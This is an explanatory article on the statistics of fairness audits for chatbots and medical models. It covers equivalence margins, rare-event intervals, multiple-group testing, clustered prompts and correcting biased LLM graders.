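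For 80% power with a margin of 0.80 to 1.25, the test requires about 344 harmful answers in each group, because the logarithm of 1.25, which is 0.223, must be at least 2.93 standard errors. If 1% of answers are harmful, the auditor needs about 34,000 requests per group, and if 0.1% are harmful, about 344,000. An unlimited number of requests from the larger group would halve the requirement for the smaller one, to 172 harmful answers.

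A margin on the difference can require less data, but only because it allows a larger relative gap. With a harm rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the auditor needs about 17,000 requests per group, and one group's harm rate could still be nearly twice the other's. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) recommends setting the precision of an estimate relative to the size of the rate.

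An auditor who can't run 344,000 requests can use prompts that are more likely to produce harmful answers. If the chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of these prompts, about 3,100 per group are enough for the ratio margin. A pass would then show that the chatbot gives harmful answers to these prompts at similar rates for both groups. The auditor would need a separate argument to extend that claim to ordinary use.

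### When there are no harmful answers at all

Suppose the auditor sends ten harmful requests about each of two groups and gets no harmful answers. Both observed rates are zero, so the estimated standard error is also zero. The 90% interval then runs from zero to zero, so the chatbot passes with any margin. This brings back the incentive to run small audits, because a chatbot with a low harm rate is most likely to produce no harmful answers when the sample is tiny.

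A better calculation starts from the true harm rate *r*. If the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful ones in *n* requests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The largest rate that the data do not rule out at the 5% level is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the harm rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 requests without a harmful answer. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to reports on keyhole surgery in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

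*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff also use the rule of three for age and gender subgroups. They have to put the subgroup's own size into the formula. If a trial of 3,000 patients has no cases of a side effect, the upper limit is 0.1% for the whole trial but 2% for a subgroup of 150. Eypasch warns against reading the higher limit as a sign of higher risk, since it only reflects the smaller sample.

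The rule of three also gives a conservative limit on the gap between two groups. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers to 300 requests about one group or to 3,000 about another. By the rule, the first group's harm rate is at most 1% and the second's is at most 0.1%. Neither rate can be below zero, so the first can exceed the second by at most 1 percentage point, and the second can exceed the first by at most 0.1 points. The rule already uses the 5% level for each direction, as an equivalence test requires, so the chatbot passes with any margin above 1 point.

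To pass with a margin of 0.1 percentage points on this basis, the chatbot would need to answer slightly more than 3,000 requests about each group with no harmful answers. If its true harm rate were 0.1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing so for one group. With a ratio margin, finding no harmful answers for either group cannot show equivalence, however large the sample, because that result is equally compatible with harm rates of one in a million for both groups and with one group's rate being a hundred times the other's.

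### Choosing an interval for small counts

The Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus a number of standard errors, is also unreliable when the counts are small but not zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations of language models with known success rates and found that, with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Those simulations covered success rates from 0% to 100%, and the problem is worse for rare events. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023), 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 87% of the time when the sample was large enough to expect five events.

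Score intervals are the usual replacement for the simple interval, which calculates the standard error from the observed rate and so implies perfect precision when that rate is zero. The Wilson score interval, used for a single rate, calculates the standard error separately for each possible true rate and keeps the rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. In the rare-event experiment, the Wilson interval's coverage was 96%.

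For a difference between two rates, Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals for the two groups. Suppose a chatbot gives 1 harmful answer to 100 requests about one group and 10 to 1,000 about another, so both observed rates are 1%. The simple 90% interval for the gap runs from −1.7 to 1.7 points, so the chatbot passes if the allowed margin is two points. Newcombe's interval runs from −1.0 to 3.4 points, which extends past that margin, so the result is inconclusive. Newcombe's result is more sensible, because one harmful answer in 100 is weak evidence against a true rate of 3% or 4%.

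The choice of interval matters less with larger counts. For the audit that found 10 refusals in 100 requests and 60 in 1,000, Newcombe's interval runs from −0.2 to 10.1 points instead of −1.1 to 9.1, and the result is inconclusive either way. McGrath and Burke likewise found that four common intervals for a single rate performed similarly once they also required good precision relative to the rate.

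The Miettinen-Nurminen method is another score interval for differences, and Koopman's is a score interval for ratios. Watson and colleagues suggest switching to methods such as Koopman's if the auditor expects fewer than five cases in any relevant cell of the table, for example fewer than five missed cancers in one group. They call this rule conservative. In their *EGFR* example, only about 67 of the patients of Asian ancestry would lack the mutation, and with a specificity of 99% the model would wrongly flag fewer than one of them. That is below the threshold of five, but the finding of high power for specificity is still believable. If the model flagged none of the 67, the rule of three would put its specificity at 95.5% or higher, well inside a ratio margin of 0.80.

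Score intervals are approximations, so the risk of a wrongful pass can slightly exceed 5%. An auditor who must guarantee the limit, perhaps because a regulator requires it, can use an exact method. For a single rate, the standard one is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, point out that the name "exact" is confusing, because exact intervals often contain the true value more frequently than their stated level. They are therefore wider, which makes a pass harder to get.

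To compare two rates, Fay and Hunsberger recommend exact unconditional methods when power matters and conditional ones, related to Fisher's exact test, when speed does. If a strict guarantee isn't vital, they suggest mid-p, a less cautious version of the conditional test. They also advise using central intervals, which limit the error separately at each end. An equivalence test needs this because it uses each end of the interval as a separate one-sided test. Some exact intervals are shorter because they limit only the combined error, so an auditor can't use them this way.

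Adding people to a very small sample can lower the power of an exact test. Fay and Hunsberger describe a significance test with nine people in the first group and true rates of 40% and 90%. Its power is 62% with seven people in the second group but 54% with eight. An auditor planning a very small exact test should therefore calculate its power directly for the sample sizes available.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals for small comparisons. These start from a prior assumption about each rate, in their case that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and update it with the data. The intervals had good coverage in their simulations and take only a few lines of code. But that coverage is an average over many possible rates, which is weaker than a guarantee for a particular chatbot's rate. The assumption that all rates are equally likely is also hard to defend for harms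 expected to be rare.

The method used to calculate the confidence interval can decide whether a test is passed. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* (Bai, Komorowski and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the results of 216 antibiotic comparisons that had a declared non-inferiority margin. Five methods agreed on 211 of them. In the remaining 5 comparisons, the new treatment passed with the simple interval, but the result was inconclusive with Newcombe's method and the Miettinen-Nurminen method. Disagreements were more common in small trials with high success rates, which are the closest match to testing a small group for a rare harm. Of 18 such trials, 17 passed with the simple interval and 14 with either of those two methods. For about 60% of all the comparisons that Bai and colleagues examined, the trial report did not name the method. An auditor should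 name the method when declaring the margin, since a developer who can choose it afterwards may be able to turn an inconclusive result into a pass.

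## Testing many groups, and groups too small to pass

An audit of two groups supports a claim about only those two, but developers usually want to say that a chatbot treats everyone alike. "Everyone" could mean ten ethnic groups, or every combination of ethnicity, sex and age.

Checking each attribute separately can miss large gaps. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of harmless requests from young men and older women, and 2% of those from young women and older men. If the four groups are the same size, the refusal rate is 6% for men, for women, for the young and for the old. The chatbot would pass the equivalence tests for sex and age while refusing some people five times as often as others.

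Groups that combine several demographic traits quickly become small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a study of how to train fairer models, divided an income dataset by race, sex, age and native country, and by every combination of them. A training set of 4,522 people produced about 228 overlapping groups, averaging 20 people each. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) that such small groups make fairness hard to verify as well as to achieve.

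### Passing every group, or passing groups one at a time

Suppose an auditor compares each of ten groups with a very large reference group, and the developer may claim "the same for everyone" only if all ten pass. The auditor can run each test at the usual 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, because the developer can make a false overall claim only if a group whose gap exceeds the margin wrongly passes. Two one-sided tests need no correction for the same reason.

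Requiring every group to pass lowers the test's statistical power. If the chatbot treats all ten groups identically and each has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). With twenty groups, the figure is about 1%. For an 80% chance that all ten pass, each needs a 98% chance. With a 6% refusal rate and a two-point margin, that raises the number of requests needed per group from about 1,200 to about 2,200. One very small group can also prevent the auditor from claiming equivalence across all ten, however much data they have on the other nine.

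A developer might instead want to name the groups that pass, as in "The chatbot treats these seven groups like the reference group." This requires a correction because each group's test is a separate chance to make a false claim. If all ten true gaps were exactly at the margin, at least one group would wrongly pass about 40% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by ten, so a group passes only if its 99% interval lies inside the margin. Each group then needs about 2,100 requests for an 80% chance of passing.

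The developer has to choose between these claims in advance. If it plans to claim "the same for everyone", sees one of ten groups fail and then advertises the other nine, it has switched to separate claims without applying the correction for multiple tests.

### Which group to compare with

Suppose a chatbot's true refusal rate is 6% for a group that makes up 60% of users, 4.5% for a group that makes up 30%, and 7.5% for the remaining 10%. The two smaller groups each differ from the largest by 1.5 points, which is inside a two-point margin. All three groups are also within two points of the overall average, 5.7%. But the smallest group is three points worse off than the best-treated group, so the chatbot would fail a large enough audit that compared those two.

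Comparing with the overall average is especially lenient for large groups, because each group is part of the average. If a group makes up a share $q$ of users, its gap from the average is $1-q$ times its gap from everyone else. For example, if the chatbot refuses requests from one half of users three percentage points more often than requests from the other half, each half's refusal rate is only 1.5 points from the average. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare each group with everyone outside it. They say that using the whole population instead typically makes little difference, which is true for the small groups they have in mind.

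Comparing every group with the best-treated one is a strict standard, but the auditor rarely knows in advance which group that is. If the auditor picks the group with the lowest observed refusal rate, the choice depends partly on chance. If a chatbot's true refusal rate were 6% for each of ten groups, and the auditor had 1,200 requests from each, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 2.1 percentage points.

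The auditor can avoid this by testing the widest gap, which means requiring every pair of groups to pass (45 pairs for ten groups). The 45 tests need no correction either, because the chatbot can wrongly pass overall only if the pair with the largest true gap wrongly passes. But the auditor needs about 5,200 requests per group for an 80% chance of passing a perfectly fair chatbot, compared with 2,200 when a very large group is the reference.

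A claim that a chatbot treats all groups the same implies that even the widest gap between any two groups is small. If the auditor can't test that gap, they can reasonably compare each group with the largest one, because its rate is estimated most precisely. The report should then claim only that each group is within two percentage points of the largest group, since two of the other groups could still be almost four points apart.

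Published audits seldom isolate the effect of the reference group. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, audited COMPAS, software that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. With White defendants as the reference, they flagged Black men under 25, for whom a high-risk label was more often correct. With the overall average as the reference, they flagged women under 25 and White defendants over 45, for whom it was less often correct. But in the second test they also looked for gaps in the opposite direction, so the change of reference explains at most part of the difference.

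### What a certificate means

Several statistical methods promise to "certify" a system as fair for many groups at once. What the certificate means depends on the null hypothesis.

In Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, the null hypothesis is that a group's gap is at least as large as a tolerance chosen beforehand. They call this a "bioequivalence" null, after the drug trials. A certificate from their method is therefore a pass in an equivalence test. They also offer simultaneous intervals, which work roughly as follows:

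1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the audit data, at random and with replacement.
2. Calculate how far each group's gap has moved from its original value, scaled so that tiny groups don't dominate, and record the largest movement.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest movement exceeds in only 5% of the datasets.

The auditor uses that value to set the width of every group's interval. In about 95% of large audits, all the intervals will contain their true gaps, so the auditor can quote any of them after looking at them all. Black women and women under 25 include some of the same people, so their estimated gaps tend to move together. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method takes that overlap into account.

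Cherian and Candès hold certificates to a stricter standard than flags, which mark groups whose gap exceeds the tolerance, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. They limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but for flags they limit only the expected share that are false. If that share is set at 10%, an auditor who raises 20 flags should expect about two to be wrong.

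These guarantees hold for large samples. Cherian and Candès tested the certificates on simulated data, using ranges of a numerical variable as the groups. They aimed for a 10% risk of issuing any false certificate. In one simulation, the actual risk was 14.5% with 100 observations and 17% with 400, and it fell below 10% only with 1,600. In another, the method certified 4% of the groups that should have been certified with 100 observations, and 57% with 1,600.

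Tang and colleagues use the same word for something different, a significance test. Their null hypothesis is that every group's gap is exactly zero, and their algorithm returns "Model fairness certified" if the p-value is at or above the chosen level. It would certify the chatbot that refused 10 of 100 requests from one group and 60 of 1,000 from another, but not the one with rates of 6.6% and 6.0% on very large samples.

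Like any significance test, Tang and colleagues' method limits only the risk of denying a certificate to a perfectly equal system. It doesn't limit the risk of certifying an unequal one, although they say it offers rigorous guarantees against error.

Testing all the groups jointly makes this worse, because the developer can hide a gap by adding groups. Suppose one group's gap is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Testing that group alone gives a p-value of 0.012, so the system fails. Suppose the test also includes nine separate groups that differ from the reference only by chance. The joint statistic is the sum of the squared gaps, measured in standard errors, so it would typically be about 6.25 + 9, or 15.25. With ten groups, that gives a p-value of 0.12, and the system is certified.

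Tang and colleagues have a test with a tolerance band, but its null hypothesis is that the gap lies inside the band. The test can show that a group's gap is outside the band, but a group does not pass just because the test fails to show this.

Their intervals would be more useful than their certificates if an auditor compared them with a margin. In the COMPAS data, a high-risk label was correct more often for Black than for White defendants, with a 90% interval for the difference of 2.2 to 5.5 percentage points. This interval looks too narrow. If the label was right about 60% of the time, an ordinary interval based on the same 2,174 defendants would extend at least 3.5 points either way, compared with about 1.7 here. An auditor should check this before relying on the method, because intervals that are too narrow produce false passes.

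*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses "certified" in a third sense. It calls a gap certified when the data show that the gap is real, so certification counts against the system. To interpret a claim that an audit "certified" a group, readers need to know which hypothesis the data had to reject.

### Too small to fail and too small to pass

A group can be so small that no result would count as evidence of discrimination. Ferrara and colleagues calculated when this happens for a test whose null hypothesis is a gap of zero. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least 6 people in a group of 10 for the difference to be significant. With an overall rejection rate of 50%, it must reject at least 9.

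If the system rejects 90% of people overall, a two-sided test at the 5% level can't detect a higher rejection rate in a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the system rejects all of them. With 35 members, the test can detect a difference only if all of them are rejected. The chance of that at a 90% rate is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the most the test allows in one direction. Ferrara and colleagues call this range of group sizes below 35 the "no-power" zone.

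Their method uses the standard normal approximation when every relevant count is at least 30 and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. This gives more trustworthy intervals for small groups, but a group in the no-power zone still can't pass.

A small group can fail an equivalence test even when its observed rate equals the overall rate. If the overall rejection rate is 30%, a group of 10 with the same observed rate has a 90% interval of about 24 points either way, so it could pass only with a margin wider than about 24 points.

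Roy and colleagues' tests on synthetic patients show how often audits run into these limits. They measured disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in either the share of sick patients the model caught or the share of healthy patients it wrongly flagged. The gap between age groups averaged 11.3 percentage points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 32.9 points. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed gap was smaller than the smallest detectable gap.

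The problem became extreme when Roy and colleagues combined race with insurance. The smallest group had about three patients with the disease, and by the same formula the smallest detectable gap was 102 points, although a gap can't exceed 100. The observed gaps were also the largest in the benchmark, averaging 70 points. With three patients, a detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so large gaps will often appear by chance. Roy and colleagues had not planned tests for these combinations and don't present the gaps as findings.

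*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measured how detection of performance gaps improves with group size. It used simulated data in which a model caught 85% of positive cases in a large reference group and 70% in some small groups, a gap of 15 points. The table shows how often the study detected this gap. The last column gives the calculated probability that a small group with no gap would pass an equivalence test with a 15-point margin.

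| Positive cases in the small group | 15-point gap detected | Group with no gap passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | never |
| 30 | 52% | about half the time |
| 120 | 95% | about 99% |

With only five cases in a group, an audit will almost certainly be inconclusive, whether or not the model is fair. The study's training method mainly corrects gaps that the data can establish, so it may also leave a real gap in such a small group uncorrected. The study acknowledges this and recommends treating the group as unresolved.

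### Options for a group that cannot pass

The best option is usually to get more cases. For a chatbot, the auditor can write more prompts, though these support a narrower claim than real traffic would. For a medical model, the auditor has to find more patients, which may mean repeatedly asking the same small community to take part in studies.

Lengthening the audit takes less effort but more time. If a group sends 100 harmless requests a month, the auditor needs a year to collect 1,200. If the developer updates the chatbot during that year, the data come from more than one version, and the average could pass even if the current version would not. Members of the group also have to use the chatbot for a year without knowing how it treats them.

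Pooling small groups gives a result sooner, but that result applies only to the pooled group. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B declined 43% of questions from Indigenous users and 25% from mixed-race users. An auditor who merged equal numbers of the two would report 34%, which is 9 percentage points off for each group. Pooling is easiest to defend when the auditor has a reason to expect the system to treat the groups alike, and the auditor should decide whether to pool before seeing the groups' rates.

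#### Borrowing information from other groups

A hierarchical model is a compromise between testing a small group alone and pooling it with others. It assumes that the groups' true gaps come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the groups, and pulls each group's estimate towards the center. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the gaps are centered on zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and a group has an observed gap $d$ with standard error $s$, the new estimate is

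$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,d$$

The model hardly changes precise estimates of a gap, but it shrinks noisy ones almost to zero. If the groups are similar, this reduces the average error, because most large gaps in small groups are due to chance. But the model shrinks real gaps in small groups in the same way.

Suppose the larger groups suggest that gaps have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The chatbot's true refusal rate is 6% for the reference group and 12% for one small group. The auditor has 50 requests from the small group, and the chatbot refused six of them. The observed gap therefore equals the true gap of six points, but its standard error is 4.6 points. The model multiplies the observed gap by 1/(1 + 4.6²), or 4.5%, and so estimates a gap of only 0.3 points.

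The group's own 90% interval runs from −1.6 to 13.6 points, which is inconclusive. The model's interval runs from −1.3 to 1.9, so the chatbot passes at a two-point margin even though the true gap is six points. This pass comes almost entirely from the other groups' data. A group with no requests would get an interval from −1.6 to 1.6 and would also pass.

More data weakens the effect, but slowly. If the small group had 1,000 requests and the same refusal rate, the interval from its data alone would run from 4.3 to 7.7 points and clearly fail, but the model's interval would run from 1.7 to 4.1 points and be inconclusive.

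An auditor can still use a hierarchical model to decide which groups to sample next. But it is a poor basis for passing a small group, because its error rate holds only on average across groups. The rate can be much worse for an unusual group, which is the one the audit most needs to find. Priors based on past data, which Ferrara and colleagues allow in their Bayesian test, carry a similar risk. If the previous version of a chatbot treated a group well, a strong prior could allow the new version to pass before anyone has tested it properly.

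#### Changing the claim or the evidence

The auditor could declare a wider margin for the small group. With 100 requests, a 6% refusal rate and a very large reference group, a fair chatbot would need a margin of about seven points to have an 80% chance of passing. That margin would allow the chatbot to refuse the small group more than twice as often as everyone else. Even when declared openly, a wider margin gives the weakest guarantee to the group with the least data. It is hard to defend unless a seven-point gap would also be acceptable for a large group.

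Evidence about how the system works can reveal problems that a small sample can't. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining the decision procedure, the features it uses, the causal path from group membership to outcome, and documented practice. An auditor with 50 chatbot requests can read every refusal and check whether the developer's rules treat a group's name as a warning sign. These checks may explain a gap, or lead to a fix before anyone has measured one, but they don't produce a rate to compare with a margin.

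Some process checks also have the small-sample problem they were meant to avoid. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes training a second model to predict people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. If they aren't, there may be no difference, or the second model may have had data on too few people to learn from.

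When none of these options works, the auditor should report the group's result as inconclusive, along with the number of cases, the confidence interval and the smallest margin the data support. The developer then can't claim that the system performs the same for everyone, even if it does. The group also has no assurance about the system's safety for them, and there may be no one responsible for finding out more. If eight of ten groups passed and two were inconclusive, the developer can still say so, provided the auditor corrected for making separate claims. But it shouldn't omit those two and say that every group tested passed.

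## Computing the interval when prompts repeat, graders err and group labels are guessed

The intervals so far assume that each request is an independent draw, that graders judge every answer correctly, and that the auditor knows which group each request belongs to. When one of these assumptions fails, the interval is often too narrow or centered on the wrong value.

An interval that is too narrow makes a significance test more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist, and an equivalence test more likely to pass a system whose gap is too large. If the auditor's standard error is half what it should be, a significance test will find a difference between identical groups about 33% of the time instead of 5%. With the same mistake, an equivalence test will pass a system whose gap is exactly at the margin about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

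### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Suppose an auditor writes 100 harmless prompts about each of two groups and samples 50 answers to each prompt, for 5,000 answers per group. The chatbot refuses 6.5% of the time for one group and 6.0% for the other. If the answers were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from −0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, and the chatbot would pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin.

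But a prompt that triggers one refusal will probably trigger more. If the auditor has *n* answers in total and *m* per prompt, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, which is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts and 1 if they are always the same. The denominator is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' values, credits to the survey statistician Kish.

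With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 5,000 answers provide about as much information as 196 independent ones. The standard error is five times as large, the interval runs from −3.5 to 4.5 points, and the result changes from a pass to inconclusive.

A correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt is realistic. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are). At the highest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B's five answers all got the same label for 76% of prompts. The model refused about 79% of the time, so if its answers were independent, all five would have got the same label for only about 31% of prompts. That much agreement implies a correlation above 0.5, at least for harmful prompts.

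Sampling more answers per prompt can't solve the problem, because the effective sample size never exceeds the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 200 in this example. The same budget spent on 5,000 different prompts would give 5,000 independent cases.

Prompts written from the same template also resemble each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a benchmark gives as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size. Published results often omit the information readers need to correct for this. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produced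 such a response, but not for the share of responses that were more harmful than the refusal, which is what matters to users.

The auditor can avoid estimating ρ by calculating each prompt's refusal rate and treating those 100 rates as the data. The standard error then comes from how much the rates vary between prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. According to *GYROval*, the standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 a nominal 5% error rate becomes 8% to 12%. For small clustered datasets, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate.

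### Matched prompts

If the prompts for the two groups are identical except for the group's name, the auditor should analyze them in pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs with one answer to each prompt. The chatbot refuses both versions of 40 prompts, only group A's version of 25, and only group B's version of 20. The refusal rates are again 6.5% and 6.0%. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs in which the chatbot refused only one version, and *d* is the gap, the standard error is

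$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\right)}$$

This gives 0.67 points and a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.6, so the chatbot passes with a two-point margin. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would give an interval from −1.3 to 2.3, which is inconclusive. If each version of a prompt has several answers, the auditor should average them before taking the difference.

Pairing can widen the interval. Knopov and Shvai compared pairs of neural networks that started from the same random seed, and found that when one network in a pair did well, the other tended to do slightly worse. Ignoring the pairs therefore made the interval too narrow. The auditor should choose the analysis that matches the audit's design, even if another gives a narrower interval.

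### Variation between training runs

Training the same model twice with different random seeds produces two models that behave somewhat differently. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their training seed. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.2 points on one task and 6.1 points on another.

Adding test prompts doesn't reduce the variation between runs. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with large differences between runs, 95% intervals that accounted only for the choice of test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Including more runs didn't help, because the intervals still didn't account for the differences between them.

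If the developer claims only that the current version of its chatbot treats two groups alike, the auditor can ignore variation between training runs. But if it claims that the training method produces equal treatment, the unit of analysis is the training run, and the developer has to train and test several models. This would usually cost too much for a large chatbot, so the auditor should name the tested version when reporting a pass.

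### Systems that always give the same answer

Huang and Hooker point out that an insurer's pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer profile. Auditors usually fit a regression to estimate the price gap between groups after adjusting for legitimate risk factors. The ordinary standard error treats whatever the regression doesn't explain as random noise with the same spread for everyone. A fixed algorithm has no such noise, so the unexplained part is the mismatch between a simple regression and a more complicated pricing rule, which can be larger for one group than for another.

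The remaining uncertainty comes from which profiles the auditor happened to draw. Huang and Hooker estimate it with a "sandwich" formula called HC3:

$$(X^\top X)^{-1}\left(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top \frac{r_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2}\right)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

Here *X* is the table of profiles, *x*ᵢ is one profile, *r*ᵢ is the regression's error on it, and *h*ᵢ measures how strongly that profile influences its own prediction. The square root of the diagonal entry for the group variable is the standard error of the gap. This formula uses each profile's own error, whereas the ordinary formula uses a common average.

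In the chatbot audit with 10 refusals in 100 requests and 60 in 1,000, a regression on group alone gives a standard error of 2.6 points with the ordinary formula and 3.1 with the sandwich formula. The formula that earlier sections used for two rates also gives 3.1, because it already allows for a different spread in each group. The sandwich correction therefore matters mainly when the auditor adjusts for other variables.

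In Huang and Hooker's audit of 34 insurers, the corrected standard error was between 0.69 and 1.78 times the ordinary one, although the correction changed no verdict on the price gap itself. The ordinary standard error can be too small or too large, and the auditor has to calculate both versions to find out which. A test that compares two regressions on the same prices needs a further correction, because the two results are not independent.

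A language model is close to a fixed system when its temperature is zero and its version doesn't change. If its answers are identical every time, ρ is 1, and 50 answers to one prompt count as one. But Larsen found that even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs, partly because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and partly because the grader was inconsistent. At a temperature of 1, 13% to 24% did. The sandwich formula is a sensible default for any regression because it is valid for large samples whether or not the answers vary, provided the prompts are independent draws.

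The auditor should still test at the temperature users get. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that sampling more prompts, wordings and answers averages out their random variation, but not the effect of choosing a particular temperature, model or scoring method. It recommends repeating the analysis with other choices and reporting how much the result changes.

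### Graders that miss more harm in one language

Most large audits use another language model to grade the answers. If the true harm rate is θ, and the grader catches a share *q*₁ of harmful answers and correctly clears a share *q*₀ of harmless ones, the harm rate it reports will on average be

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Even a grader that is equally accurate for both groups makes the test easier to pass, because it multiplies the true gap by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1. If it catches 70% of harmful answers (*q*₁ = 0.7) and clears 90% of harmless ones (*q*₀ = 0.9), a true gap of 3 points appears as 1.8, which is inside a two-point margin.

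Grader accuracy that differs between groups can distort the comparison more. Suppose the grader correctly passes 99% of harmless answers in two languages, but flags 90% of harmful answers in language A and only 50% in language B. The auditor has 5,000 independent answers in each language.

| True harm rates, A and B | Reported harm rates | 90% interval for B minus A, in points | Verdict at two points |
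|---|---|---|---|
| 6% and 10% | 6.3% and 5.9% | −1.2 to 0.3 | pass, though the true gap is 4 |
| 10% and 10% | 9.9% and 5.9% | −4.9 to −3.1 | fail, though the true gap is 0 |

Graders' accuracy seems to vary by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes in which people checked an AI grader's verdicts in ten languages. The grader disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, but on no more than 5% in English. In the most common type of disagreement, the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. These figures combine missed harms with false alarms, so they can't be used to correct a harm rate, and most languages had few human reviewers. But disagreements this large could easily create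 or hide a two-point gap.

Other studies check the grader in several languages but publish only one average. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement with people, based on 200 answers per language. *IndicSafe* (2026) pools 12 South Asian languages into an agreement score of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either average could hide a language in which the grader does badly. Published figures on grader accuracy by race, sex or age are even harder to find.

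Whether a grader's average agreement with people is good enough depends on the size of the gap being measured. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but 43.9% in languages with little online text, such as Yoruba and Khmer. Their grader agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 answers. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain a 44-point gap, but they are far too common to support a claim about a two-point gap.

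The grader's instructions also affect the result. *When Safety Speaks a Language* tells its grader to count incoherent answers as safe, which makes a model look safer in languages it handles poorly. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, uses a separate category for answers that are harmless only because they are incoherent or off-topic.

### Correcting the grader with human checks

If people check a sample of the answers, the auditor can estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ and solve the equation for the true harm rate:

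$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{q_1 - f}$$

Here *f* is 1 − *q*₀, the share of harmless answers that the grader wrongly flags.

For language B in the first row of the table, this gives (0.059 − 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01), or 10%, which is the true rate.

The corrected estimate is less precise, because the auditor has only estimated the grader's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its variance. If people check *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless answers, it is approximately

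$$\frac{1}{(q_1 - f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

Suppose people check 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers in each language. The corrected gap in the first row is 4 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.0. The correction removes the false pass, but it makes the interval almost four times as wide, and the result is inconclusive.

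Even a chatbot with a true harm rate of 6% in both languages could not be expected to pass with a two-point margin, because the corrected interval would extend about 2.9 points either way. An unlimited number of machine-graded answers would reduce that only to 2.6 points. Having people check 1,000 harmless answers per language instead of 200 would reduce it to 1.8. When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from harmless answers that the grader might wrongly flag, so extra human checks help most there. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot to decide how to divide the checks between harmful and harmless answers.

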